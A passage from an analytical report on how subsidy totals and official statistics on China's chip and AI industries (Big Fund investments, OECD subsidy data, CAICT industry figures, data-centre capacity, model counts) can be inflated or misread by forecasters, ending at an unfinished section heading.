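The amount a fund has raised can be larger than the amount it has invested, and only part of an investment may be a subsidy. If the Big Fund pays 100 million yuan for shares that a private investor would have valued at 80 million, the subsidy is 20 million and the other 80 million is an ordinary purchase. The fund may later sell the shares at a profit. Outsiders can't calculate the subsidy without knowing what private investors would have paid, which is usually guesswork for a young company with no market price.

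Subsidy totals can also count the same money twice, because some funds invest in other funds. Beraja and colleagues found 1,863 Chinese government venture funds with $912 billion by mid-2023, and 73% of the money the funds invested went through intermediate funds. Suppose a provincial fund raises 100 billion yuan, invests 27 billion directly in companies and puts 73 billion into a city fund, which invests it in companies. Adding the two funds' capital gives 173 billion, although companies received only 100 billion.

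To avoid this, Beraja and colleagues used shareholder records to follow the money from fund to fund through up to four layers, stopping when they reached a company that makes goods or provides services. They traced more than 90% of the money to such companies. This method is much better than adding up announcements, but the $912 billion remains hard to interpret. In one place they write that the funds "invested" this amount, and in another they call the same figure the funds' "total capital", which could include money not yet invested.

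The paper reports that the funds invested $184 billion in AI companies, or 23% of their total investment, but $184 billion is only 20% of $912 billion. The 23% would be roughly right if the researchers calculated it as a share of only the money they could trace to companies. Either way, $184 billion is an upper limit on what went to companies most people would call AI firms, because the researchers' keyword search was so broad.

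The funds raise part of their capital from state-owned companies and state banks rather than from government budgets. According to the paper, these investors are often described as "social capital". A forecaster who adds the funds' capital to a separate estimate of state banks' support for industry may count some of the money twice.

### An American award before and after revision

The gap between announcement and payment also occurs outside China, and it doesn't always mean that something went wrong. Bown and Wang (2024) describe the CHIPS Act of 2022 as a main tool of American chip policy, and add that governments increasingly also use export controls, investment screening and merger reviews. None of these would appear in a subsidy total. Lim says the Big Fund's third phase is roughly the same size as the Act, which offered $53 billion in incentives. But the Big Fund mostly buys shares,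 while the Act was designed mainly to give grants, and the $53 billion excludes a separate tax credit for building chip factories.

Intel won the largest award under the Act. The Commerce Department announced preliminary terms in March 2024 and signed a smaller final agreement that November.

| Stage of Intel's award | Grants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary terms, March 2024 | up to $8.5 billion | up to $11 billion |
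| Final agreement, November 2024 | up to $7.9 billion | none |
| Paid by August 2025 | $2.2 billion | none |
| Revised, August 2025 | the unpaid $5.7 billion became a purchase of shares | none |

By August 2025 Intel had received about 11% of the package that the US government first announced. HSMC had recorded about 12% of its planned investment by the end of 2019. A low share paid out can be a sign of careful supervision, as when the US government paid Intel in instalments for reaching agreed milestones and kept the rest of the money in public hands. Dongxihu, by contrast, had paid billions to HSMC, which had reached almost none of its milestones.

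The revision then turned the unpaid $5.7 billion from a grant into payment for shares. The government combined it with $3.2 billion from a defence programme and bought about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share, about 17% below that day's closing price. A database of announced grants would still show $7.9 billion, one of grants paid would show $2.2 billion, and a news story about the new deal would report $8.9 billion.

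Subsidy figures do not measure output. In 2022 Intel planned to start production at its first Ohio factory in 2025, but in February 2025 it postponed the factory's completion to 2030.

### Counting what companies receive

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tries to avoid these problems by looking for subsidies mainly in companies' accounts instead of in government announcements. Its MAGIC database, opened to the public in June (OECD, 2026), covers 525 of the world's largest industrial companies from 2005 to 2024. Researchers found $108 billion in subsidies in 2024 across 15 industries, or 1.3% of the companies' revenue.

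This picks up money from cities and provinces that national budgets leave out. OECD's *How Governments Back the Largest Manufacturing Firms* (2025), which explains the method using an earlier version of the database, describes three kinds of subsidy. Grants come mostly from company reports. For tax relief, the researchers estimate how much tax each company saved through special provisions. For cheap loans, they compare the interest a company paid with what a normal lender would have charged:

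cheap-loan subsidy = (benchmark interest rate − rate paid) × debt

Counting subsidy measures can rank countries in the opposite order from measuring the money companies receive. In studies that count publicly known measures, rich countries have introduced more of them than China. But when the OECD measured money received, companies based in China got three to eight times as much relative to revenue as companies based in OECD countries, depending on the region. Counts give a small programme the same weight as a huge one and inflate the totals for governments that publish every grant separately.

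Estimates of the subsidy in a below-market loan depend heavily on the benchmark interest rate. In *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick* (Li, 2026), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences objects that the OECD appears to compare Chinese loans with the Loan Prime Rate, a reference rate for bank lending to customers. For other countries, it uses rates closer to what banks charge each other, which are usually lower. Suppose a Chinese company owes 10 billion yuan at 3% interest, and a lender would want 1.5 percentage points above the base rate to cover the risk. A base rate of 3% gives a benchmark of 4.5% and a subsidy of 150 million yuan a year, while a base rate of 1.8% gives a benchmark of 3.3% and a subsidy of 30 million.

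Li tested how the choice of benchmark interest rate affects the estimated subsidy from cheap loans, using 147 large listed Chinese companies. The estimate was almost 17 times as large with the Loan Prime Rate as with the government bond yield, and more than five times as large as with an interbank rate. Those multiples exaggerate the problem, because Li's simplified formula leaves out the extra interest lenders charge for risk. Few companies can borrow as cheaply as their government, so measuring against the bond yield will show almost no subsidy anywhere. Li accepts that the OECD's full estimate wouldn't fall by as much. The objection also comes from a state institute with an interest in a smaller figure. Its point about comparable benchmarks is sound, but the OECD has not published enough of its data for outsiders to settle the question.

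The OECD calls its comparison conservative because the database leaves out some important kinds of support. It doesn't yet count cheap land, cheap energy, or shares that governments buy on generous terms, which is how the Big Fund works. It also leaves out smaller companies, so HSMC's 8.2 billion yuan would not appear. An earlier OECD report, *Measuring distortions in international markets*, did include generous share purchases and found more than $50 billion of support for 21 chip companies around the world between 2014 and 2018. That total is close to the American lobby group's figure for the Big Fund, but the two measure different things.

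The database also assigns each company to the country of its headquarters or main operations, which isn't always the country that paid the subsidy. American chip companies, for example, have received tax relief in China and Malaysia. Chinese companies get nearly all their subsidies at home, so the figures for China better reflect its own policy. Subsidies to chipmakers based in China reached nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022, while the worldwide industry average from 2005 to 2024 was just over 2%.

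Subsidies can fall as a share of revenue even when governments pay more. Chip companies received more in subsidies in 2024 than in 2023, but their sales grew by about 30%, so the share fell slightly. In solar panels, subsidies fell but sales fell faster, so the share rose.

Even this evidence is getting harder to collect. The OECD reports that many Chinese companies that used to list their government grants one by one now publish only a total, and some large state-owned aerospace companies no longer put their accounts online. Governments are supposed to report their subsidies to the World Trade Organization, but the share of members that reported nothing rose from 23% in 1995 to 70% in 2025.

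For AI forecasts, the database's larger gap is that it leaves out software and cloud computing. It covers chips and telecommunications equipment, so it includes some of the public money behind the hardware but almost none of what reaches the companies that train models.

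## How output and capacity statistics become inflated

Even when a subsidy has paid for something real, official statistics can overstate how much of it there is. Suppose a city has a data centre that can perform 10 exaflops, or 10 billion billion calculations a second, and its customers use 3 of them. The city can inflate this in four ways:

- false reporting: it reports 15 exaflops
- a broad definition: it adds the computers in its schools and offices and reports 12
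- double counting: the owner of the data centre and the cloud company that rents it each report 10, and the city adds them up to 20
- capacity reported as use: it presents all 10 as computing power at work in local AI companies

Only false reporting requires anyone to lie, so a forecaster who looks only for fraud can miss a great deal of inflation.

### China's core AI industry

The State Council's 2017 plan called for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the plan also set targets for "related industries" of 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan for the same years. At the 2025 targets, reclassifying 8% of the related industries as core would double the core industry's reported size.

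The estimate of more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, three times the target for that year, comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research institute. CAICT's annual industry report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), describes the series as the institute's own calculation and gives more than 900 billion yuan for 2024, up 24% from 2023.

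That growth rate implies about 730 billion yuan in 2023. The 2017 plan gave no starting figure, but Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cites a private estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for that year, and Zeng cites an estimate of 57 billion for 2019. Reaching 730 billion four years later would take growth of 89% a year. It would be odd for the industry to grow that fast mostly before the generative AI boom and then by only 24% in 2024. These estimates come from different organisations, and a wider definition of the industry probably explains much of the jump.

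Even two institutes under the same ministry publish very different figures. *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports that the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) puts the 2025 revenue of the "AI core sector" at 4.77 trillion yuan, about four times CAICT's figure.

| Who estimated | What they measured | Yuan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State Council (target set in 2017) | Core AI industry | 400 billion |
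| CAICT | AI industry | more than 1.2 trillion |
| CCID | AI core sector | 4.77 trillion |
| Shanghai | The city's AI industry | more than 550 billion |
| Beijing (forecast that November) | The city's core AI industry | more than 450 billion |

The city figures in the table come from Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) and Wang and Kang's *北京AI产业规模今年将超4500亿元* (2025). They add up to about 1 trillion yuan. According to ITHome's *中国信通院：2025 年我国人工智能产业规模超 1.2 万亿元，同比增长 40%* (2026), CAICT says that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong together make up more than 80% of the national industry. Even a 90% share would give the five about 1.08 trillion yuan, leaving only about 80 billion for Guangdong (home of Huawei and Tencent), Zhejiang (home of Alibaba) and Shandong combined. The cities may define AI more broadly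 than CAICT does, or both cities may count the same company, for example when a Beijing firm has a large subsidiary in Shanghai. Either way, adding up local figures would give a national total well above CAICT's.

Statisticians are still working out what counts as part of the AI industry. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), a conference paper, describes a method that Chinese statisticians are trying out at provincial level. They divide the industry into computing services, data services, algorithmic models and "intelligent terminals". They include every company in sectors that fall wholly within the definition, then screen other sectors for firms that do some AI work. China Daily reported in August 2026 that CAICT had led the drafting of two standards for defining the AI sector and identifying AI companies. The ministry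 was therefore publishing totals before there was a common definition of the industry.

Intelligent terminals, such as AI phones and computers, show how much the definition matters. China shipped more than 100 million of them in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua. If they sold for an average of 3,000 yuan each, those shipments would be worth 300 billion yuan, a quarter of CAICT's total for the whole of 2025. Counting their full price as AI output would include the value of screens, batteries and cameras. CCID's researchers complain that companies overuse the label "AI terminal" and that there is no agreement on how intelligent a device must be to qualify.

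Revenue figures also count some output more than once. Suppose a designer sells a chip for 100 yuan to a server maker, which sells the server for 150 yuan to a cloud company. The cloud company then uses the server to provide services worth 250 yuan. The three firms' revenues add up to 500 yuan, although the customer received services worth only 250. Value added avoids this double counting by subtracting what each firm bought from the others, which gives 100 + 50 + 100 = 250 yuan.

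China's National Bureau of Statistics measures the wider digital economy by value added. Its *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) puts the core digital industries at 14.1 trillion yuan for 2024. CCID's figures imply digital industry revenue of about 35 trillion yuan for 2025, some 2.5 times as much. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the years differ and the definitions probably do too. But if CAICT's 1.2 trillion yuan is revenue and the same ratio applies, the AI industry's value added would be around 500 billion yuan. It is therefore risky to compare the 1.2 trillion figure with GDP, which is a sum of value added.

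Old figures also reappear under new dates. A CCID outlook published in January 2026 cites ministry data that put the core industry at more than 900 billion yuan as of September 2025, the same figure that CAICT gives for 2024. The 1.2 trillion yuan that a ministry official announced in December 2026 matches CAICT's estimate for 2025. The repeated figures probably understate the industry's current size, but a forecaster who used the announcement dates would calculate the wrong growth rate.

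CAICT's breakdown is more useful than its total. Models and frameworks made up 7% of the total in 2025, only about 84 billion yuan, but had grown by 189%. Infrastructure grew by 59% and applications by 22%. Weighted by each segment's share, these rates produce overall growth of 40%, so the estimate is at least internally consistent. They also imply that infrastructure contributed about half of the growth, and models only 16%. The 84 billion is a better starting point for forecasts of frontier capability, though even this measures sales and spending rather than model quality.

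### How economists caught inflated output

Comparing the two cities with the national total resembles a check economists have made on Chinese GDP. In 2019 Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song published a forensic examination of China's national accounts, which rely on data from local governments. For years the provinces' GDP figures added up to more than the national figure. The National Bureau of Statistics knew this and adjusted the local data down by about 5% of GDP on average from the mid-2000s.

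The economists then estimated the output of industrial firms, wholesalers and retailers from value-added tax records, which are harder to inflate than output reports because somebody has to pay the tax. They also used other measures that local officials could not easily manipulate, such as electricity use and night-time brightness in satellite images. They found that local exaggeration grew after 2008, while the bureau's correction did not keep up. By their estimate, official figures overstated national growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016. Tax records are imperfect too, since receipts also change when firms evade more tax or governments grant more exemptions.

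Some local governments have admitted to reporting false figures. In January 2018, Inner Mongolia said that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. The national bureau has since taken over the calculation of provincial GDP, which removes the easiest opportunity for exaggeration. AI industry figures lack this protection. Shanghai's came from its economic commission and Beijing's from its science commission, both of which are responsible for developing the industry they were measuring.

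Companies that give false data to the statistical authorities can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or 500,000 in serious cases, according to the law printed in the Beijing statistics bureau's survey rules for the digital economy. Xuhui district's reward for a single model filing was ten times the maximum fine. The fine alone would do little to deter a firm that expected a large subsidy for looking bigger, though obtaining a grant by fraud can bring much heavier penalties.

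A forecaster can apply the economists' method to AI by checking reported growth against records that cost money to inflate. If a city reports that its AI industry grew by 40%, the AI companies' tax payments, payrolls and electricity bills should have risen too. They needn't rise by the same amount, since a software firm can double its sales without doubling its staff. But if none of them rose, the city has probably changed its definition of the AI industry or invented some of the growth.

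### Chips made in China and chips made by Chinese companies

China's statistics bureau reports chip output as a number of integrated circuits, so a chip that controls a washing machine's motor counts the same as one that trains AI models. Suppose country A makes 10 billion simple chips that sell for 10 cents each, and country B makes 1 million AI chips that sell for $20,000 each. A makes 10,000 times as many chips, but its output is worth $1 billion and B's is worth $20 billion. A could double its unit output without learning to make anything more advanced.

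Factory capacity figures have a similar problem. According to Ito's University of Tokyo working paper, *The Chinese Government’s Financial Support for the Semiconductor Industry*, China's share of world chipmaking capacity rose from 9.7% at the end of 2015 to 15.3% at the end of 2020. Yet Chinese companies' share of world chip sales was 5% in 2020, roughly the same as in 2015. One reason for the difference is that the capacity figure includes foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

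The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China produced 15.9% of the integrated circuits the country needed in 2020, Ito reports. Without foreign-owned factories, the share was 5.9%. Foreign companies therefore made nearly two-thirds of the chips that seemed to show Chinese self-sufficiency.

Ownership matters because a foreign owner such as Samsung decides which technology to bring to its Chinese factory, and its home government or an ally can restrict the equipment. These factories add something to China's own capability by training Chinese engineers and buying from Chinese suppliers. But their output is much better evidence of what Samsung can make than of what a Chinese company could make by itself.

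Chinese official figures for self-sufficiency are higher, and they conflict with each other. Ito compares two technology roadmaps connected with Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015:

| Source | Starting figure | Target for 2020 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap of October 2015 | 41% (2015) | 49% | 75% |
| Roadmap of February 2018 | 33% (2016) | 58% | 80% |
| IC Insights estimate | 15.9% (2020) | none | none |

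The planners probably changed the definition or the data between the two roadmaps. Otherwise, self-sufficiency would have fallen by eight percentage points in a single year while the government was investing heavily in the industry. The change also made the task look much harder. The earlier roadmap required a rise of eight points in five years, and the later one required 25 points in four.

A small change in the definition of demand could produce differences this large. Suppose factories in China use chips worth $150 billion a year, with half of that value in phones and computers for export, and Chinese factories make chips worth $24 billion. A planner could justify counting every chip as demand, which makes self-sufficiency 16%, or only the chips in products that stay in China, which makes it 32%.

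Made in China 2025 also called for China to supply 70% of its own core components and key materials by 2025, and analysts often treat this as the target for chips. In January 2021 IC Insights forecast that chip production in China would fall far short, at 19.4% of the market. To reach 70%, the share would have had to more than quadruple in five years, after barely changing in the previous five. China almost certainly missed the target by a wide margin, even if progress after 2020 was much faster than IC Insights expected. But a country can miss an unrealistic target while improving quickly, so the change since 2015, measured by one consistent method, is better evidence of progress than the distance from 70%.

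Sales can also understate capability. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, could design 5-nanometre chips, but it fell out of the world's top 15 chip companies by sales in early 2021 after American restrictions cut its supplies. Its engineers still had their skills, but HiSilicon had no manufacturer that was allowed to make its most advanced designs.

Planned factories can mislead forecasters even more than existing ones. Ito lists 11 Chinese chip projects that shut down or went bankrupt, including Wuhan Hongxin. Planned investment in six of them totaled 233 billion yuan. A forecast of chip output based on construction plans would have included all six.

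### Computing power on paper and in use

China's Eastern Data, Western Computing programme was meant to use cheap electricity in the west of the country to process data from the crowded east. By 2024 China had built 633 large data centres under the programme, raising its national computing power to 268 exaflops, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist.

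In January 2026 China Daily (2026) reported a ministry figure of 1,590 exaflops for "intelligent computing" in 2025. This figure and the earlier overall total of 268 exaflops probably use different precisions, meaning the number of bits with which a chip stores each number, so comparing them could make it look as if China's computing power had grown sixfold in a year. Chinese officials usually give the overall total for 32-bit arithmetic and intelligent computing for 16-bit arithmetic, which is accurate enough for most AI training. The A100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform up to 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second or 312 trillion 16-bit ones. Reaching 268 exaflops would therefore take about 13.7 million A100s at 32 bits, but only about 860,000 at 16 bits.

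The overall total also combines ordinary servers, AI chips and supercomputers. Their capacities can be added together once converted to the same precision, but ordinary servers are still too slow to be useful for training AI models. The units can be confusing too. The Strategist says that 200 exaflops equals the capacity of El Capitan, an American supercomputer, but El Capitan managed about 1.7 exaflops in the standard supercomputer test, which uses 64-bit arithmetic. It is far faster at lower precision, so the comparison means little unless both figures use the same precision.

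These totals also measure what the machines could do if they ran all the time. Some data centres in western China were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity, while the policy goal was at least 60%. The Strategist blames local governments that offered subsidies, rent reductions and tax breaks for data centres to attract investment and raise GDP. Many of the sites lacked fast fibre links, skilled staff and nearby customers. Distance matters less for training a model than for answering users, who notice delays.

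TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* gives an even worse figure, with up to 80% of new capacity unused. It took this from MIT Technology Review, which was relaying reports in Chinese publications. The 80% is an upper limit rather than an average, and it covers only new capacity. If 68 of the country's 268 exaflops were new and 80% of those were idle, about 20% of the national total would be idle, plus any idle capacity in older data centres.

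The reports of idle capacity are still credible, because the subsidies encouraged developers to build data centres without customers. Officials announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and builders had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Some developers were selling off their chips. Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI and computing power, and the government told cities not to build large new data centres where existing ones ran below 50% of capacity.

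Demand has grown sharply since then. CAICT expected outside customers of China's public cloud services to use about 2,000 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in 2025, up from 114 trillion in 2024. By March 2026, China was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day, according to China Electronics News.

At that rate, a year's use would be about 51,000 trillion tokens, or 25 times CAICT's figure for 2025. Much of this apparent growth must come from a different definition. CAICT left out the cloud companies' use of their own models. Its figure works out at 5.5 trillion tokens a day, yet Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, reported 30 trillion a day by itself in October 2025. Token use clearly rose fast, but dividing the March 2026 figure by CAICT's would greatly exaggerate the growth.

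In its January 2026 report CAICT also described computing resources as increasingly tight. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to the present, though some data centres may still be idle, because shortage and surplus can exist at the same time. In February 2025, when reports of empty data centres were spreading, about one in eight requests to DeepSeek's R1 model failed on the 11 Chinese platforms that CAICT monitored. By September fewer than one in a hundred failed, and the platforms answered faster. Users had wanted more computing power all along, but the idle machines were in the wrong places, had the wrong chips or lacked the software to serve them.

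A forecaster should therefore drop the 80% discount for China as a whole, but still check whether a particular data centre in western China has customers. How much of the national total one developer could use for a frontier model is a separate question, because even a busy data centre may be serving thousands of small customers.

### Patents and released models

Governments also subsidise patents. Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi (2015) matched Chinese patents with survey data on large and medium-sized industrial firms and estimated that subsidy programmes had raised the number of patents by more than 30%. Programmes that paid only for successful applications also encouraged firms to make narrower claims, because examiners are more likely to approve them. Patents still tended to rise with research spending, so patent counts remained somewhat useful as an indicator. But a province that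 introduces a generous subsidy can overtake its neighbour in patent counts without producing more inventions.

Model counts need even more caution because nobody has to examine a model before its developer releases it. China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models by July 2025, or 40%, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). A company that publishes one design in eight sizes can add eight models to such a count.

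In *China’s AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies*, Thorbecke sees a real advantage in the crowded market behind these numbers. After the start-up Moonshot released a model good at coding, Alibaba improved its own within about a week. She also expects some of the companies to fail within five or ten years.

CAICT's report suggests that the number of companies developing and regularly releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, had already fallen markedly. It names nine examples of the leading language models at the end of 2025, five of them Chinese: DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3, Doubao-Seed-1.6, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.5. A forecaster would learn more about China's position from those five than from the other 1,500 or so.

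## What subsidies have actually built

Despite the many fake chips, empty factories and padded statistics, forecasters would have been wrong to predict failure for several subsidised Chinese chipmakers. Studies of thousands of ordinary companies also find that subsidies have effects, though often not the ones governments wanted.

### Three chipmakers that make working products

State funds and local governments have put large sums into SMIC, YMTC and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). SMIC makes logic chips for other companies. YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, and CXMT, based in Hefei, makes DRAM, the working memory of computers.

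SMIC made a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei in 2023, five years after TSMC began mass-producing chips of that generation. In December 2025 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, reported that SMIC's newest process had improved but was still less dense than the 5-nanometre process TSMC introduced in 2020. SMIC therefore began 2026 more than five years behind TSMC in making advanced logic chips, which include AI processors.

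YMTC is much closer to the leaders in its field. In 2022 it was selling flash chips with 232 layers of memory cells, as many as the best product that year from the American company Micron. By early 2025 CXMT was selling DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, more than four years after SK Hynix introduced it. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM chips and is harder to make than ordinary DRAM. At the start of 2026 CXMT was still preparing to mass-produce HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix had been shipping since 2022.

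Subsidies weren't the only reason for this progress. SMIC opened in 2000, long before the Big Fund existed, and American export controls later gave Chinese customers a strong reason to buy chips at home. Still, private investors alone would probably not have paid for years of losses in memory chips.

The size of an investment is a poor guide to what it builds, even at a successful company. In June 2026 the Big Fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder through a deal worth 40.6 billion yuan, as Cao (2026) reports in *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record Star Market buyout*. SMIC issued new shares to the Big Fund and four other investors in exchange for their combined 49% stake in a Beijing subsidiary, which gave SMIC full ownership. The swap itself paid for no new machines, so a database that recorded it as 40.6 billion yuan of new chip investment would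 be wrong. A consultant told Cao that SMIC wanted the deal because it was short of production capacity. That shortage is better evidence of SMIC's progress than the deal's value, because it suggests that customers want more chips than SMIC can make.

### How officials choose firms

Chinese companies get about a fifth of their research money from government subsidies, and local officials, rather than independent experts, allocate most of these subsidies. Fang, Lerner and colleagues tested whether corruption affects these decisions in *Corruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation* (2019). They compared listed companies before and after President Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign removed the top officials of their provinces. They also studied routine replacements of local technology bureau heads, assuming that a new head would owe nothing to firms that had courted the old one.

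The researchers measured a firm's merit by its patents per yuan of research spending, and its corruption by its spending on entertainment and travel. The second measure is rough, since a firm with customers in many cities has legitimate reasons to travel. In this early draft, merit and corruption had about equal influence. A one-standard-deviation increase in either was associated with roughly 10% more subsidy. After the officials left, merit mattered more and entertainment spending mattered less.

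The final version, published in 2023, covers 42 removed officials instead of 26. *How Anticorruption Enforcement Shapes R&D Subsidies and Firm Innovation in China*, a summary by the Stanford University research centre SCCEI, reports that corruption had the stronger influence before the removals. After corruption declined, a one-standard-deviation rise in subsidies was associated with a 56% increase in later innovation, measured by American patents.

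Fang and colleagues stress that their results don't show that subsidies cause innovation. Officials may just have become better at choosing firms that would have innovated anyway. The difference matters more to a government deciding whether to spend the money than to a forecaster. If subsidies go to good firms, a large subsidy is evidence that a firm is good, whether or not the money helped.

However, knowing only that a firm has received some subsidy barely helps predict whether it will reach the frontier. SCCEI reports that 99% of the firms in the study had received a research subsidy by 2018. Even if every firm with a chance of reaching the frontier was among them, knowing that a firm was subsidized would raise the estimated odds of its getting there by only about 1%.

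### Subsidies and productivity

Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, looked at what happened to firms after they received money. Since 2007, companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen have had to disclose their cash subsidies, which grew from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. The researchers estimated each firm's productivity as the part of its sales that its inputs could not explain:

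log(sales) = constant + a × log(workers) + b × log(assets) + c × log(materials) + productivity

Less productive firms tended to get more money, and their productivity then tended to grow more slowly. Subsidies for research or new equipment did no better on productivity. The clearest benefit was to employment, which suggests that some officials were trying to protect jobs.

Firms may also have used the money for other things. Managers and consultants told Branstetter and colleagues in interviews that brokers find programmes a firm qualifies for, fill in the forms and take a share of the grant. The firm's managers may barely know what the money is for, and may not change their plans.

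These results give good reason to doubt that Chinese cash grants usually make firms more productive, but they are weaker evidence about frontier technology. The researchers call their analysis largely descriptive, and it leaves out cheap loans, tax breaks and government share purchases. The sample also excludes the three chipmakers, because none was listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen during those years. Measured productivity can also fall while technical ability rises. A company that has just built a chip factory has many new assets and few new sales, so it looks unproductive while its engineers learn to run the machines.

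Estimates of a subsidy's effect can depend on research design, even for a single programme. Branstetter and colleagues describe conflicting findings on Innofund, a Chinese grant scheme for small technology firms. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched firms that won grants with similar firms that didn't, and found that the winners later patented more and became more productive. Wang, Li and Furman used the scheme's internal records to compare firms just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, and found no gain in survival, patents or venture funding. The second design is usually more convincing because firms just either side of a cut-off should be nearly alike. Part of the gain in the first study probably arose because the scheme chose better firms.

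*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimates that cash grants, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors cost about 4% of GDP a year. It also uses a model to estimate that China could produce roughly 1.2% more with the same workers and capital if industrial policy did not steer them to the wrong places. This productivity loss is substantial for an economy of China's size, but it is an average over the whole economy, and an economy with such a loss can still have a few excellent chipmakers or AI laboratories.

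### What market share shows

Two OECD figures on subsidies and market share are widely quoted. A June 2026 press release linked about 22% of expanding firms' global market-share gains to subsidies, "rising to 60% for Chinese firms". The underlying study, *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025), used data on 482 large manufacturers to estimate that a firm whose subsidies rise by one percentage point of revenue gains between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points of global market share, depending on the statistical method. This is a sizeable effect, since the median yearly change in market share was only 0.123 points.

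To get the 22% and 60%, the OECD divided the change that subsidies would predict by the change that took place:

share explained = estimated effect × (firm's subsidy rate − sector's average rate) / actual change in market share

Suppose a firm receives 3% of its revenue in subsidies, in a sector where the average is 1%, and gains 0.4 percentage points of market share in a year. The lowest estimate of the effect predicts a gain of 0.08 points, or 20% of the actual gain, and the highest predicts 0.26 points, or 65%. The choice of method could therefore greatly change the OECD's published percentages, which are given without a range.

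The two percentages also cover different groups of firms. The 22% is for firms from any country that gained market share, while the 60% (59% before rounding) is for all firms based in China, including those that lost share. Including firms that lost share can raise the percentage a lot. If one firm gains 3 points and another loses 1, and subsidies added 0.6 points to each, then subsidies explain 20% of the first firm's gain but 60% of the two firms' combined gain of 2 points. Chinese firms did receive much larger subsidies, so the real difference may still be big, but the figures don't show that subsidies matter almost three times as much in China.

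The South China Morning Post wrongly described the 60% as a share of gains in overseas markets. The OECD counted all sales, and its 2025 study found that Chinese firms had mostly gained share by selling more at home. Solar panels, ships and semiconductors were among the exceptions.

China's commerce ministry objected that the OECD had attributed the gains "solely" to subsidies and ignored economies of scale, efficiency and better technology. The word "solely" is wrong, because the OECD's figure leaves about 40% of the gains to other causes. The complaint about ignored factors is harder to dismiss, since the OECD's data can't show how much of that 40% came from better technology.

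The OECD found that subsidies did not raise productivity overall and may have lowered it. They had no clear effect on profits or on investment relative to firm size. Subsidized firms may have won customers mainly by cutting prices. But most of the tests compared subsidies with results in the same year, which is too soon for a new chip factory to show much benefit. The OECD also tested the effect on research spending, the outcome closest to technical capability, but omitted the results because they varied too much between methods.

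The averages also hide large differences between industries. Solar panels and semiconductors were among the most heavily subsidised industries in the database. Average productivity growth was among the highest in semiconductors and the lowest, below zero, in solar panels. A forecaster who knew only the subsidy totals could not have told which industry's productivity was growing.

### AI firms with government investors

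The best evidence on subsidised AI firms comes from Beraja and colleagues, who compared companies backed by government venture funds with companies backed by private ones. The government funds chose firms that had produced less software, but those firms then increased their output faster than the privately backed ones. The researchers think this counts against the idea that corruption or incompetence wasted the money.

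| Compared with AI firms that had no venture investor | Government-backed | Privately backed |
|---|---|---|
| Additional software products before investment | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Additional software products by 2023 | 7.4 | 17.6 |
| Increase in this lead | 6.3 | 14.5 |
| Additional growth in software output | about 530% | about 410% |

Government-backed firms lead only in percentage growth, where a low starting point helps. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while one that goes from four to 18 grows by 350% but adds almost three times as many products. Many of the 1.4 million firms in the comparison had probably produced no software at the start. Percentage growth from zero is undefined, so the result depends on how the researchers treated those firms.

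A simpler comparison of averages shows almost no difference in growth. Firms with at least one government investor had an average of 5.6 software products before investment and 19.5 by 2023. Firms with at least one private investor went from 7.2 to 24.1. Both averages rose to about three and a half times their starting level. But 4,115 firms had both kinds of investor and so count in both groups, which means this comparison can't separate the effects of government and private money either.

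Software counts are also a doubtful measure of AI capability because they give a frontier model the same weight as a program that schedules meetings. If investors or local officials reward firms for registering software, they can also be inflated by splitting one product into several entries. By 2023 the average firm in the sample had produced fewer than one software product, which fits the study's very broad definition of an AI firm.

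Selection is a larger problem. The study compares firms that got money with firms that didn't, controlling for their age, location and earlier software, but it can't control for everything the fund managers knew. If the managers picked firms with talented founders, those firms might have grown just as fast with someone else's money. Beraja and colleagues suggest that local funds were good at spotting promising firms nearby. As with research grants, this would make the investment less valuable as a policy but still useful to a forecaster.

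Private investors often followed the government into the same firm. Of the firms with both kinds of investor, 71% received government money first. Private investors were most likely to follow when a local government fund had invested directly rather than through another fund. They may have taken the government's investment as a sign of the firm's quality or of future favour from officials. The researchers accept that connections and corruption may play some part. Private money that follows for any of these reasons is not independent confirmation that the government chose well.

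### AI inventors after a national policy

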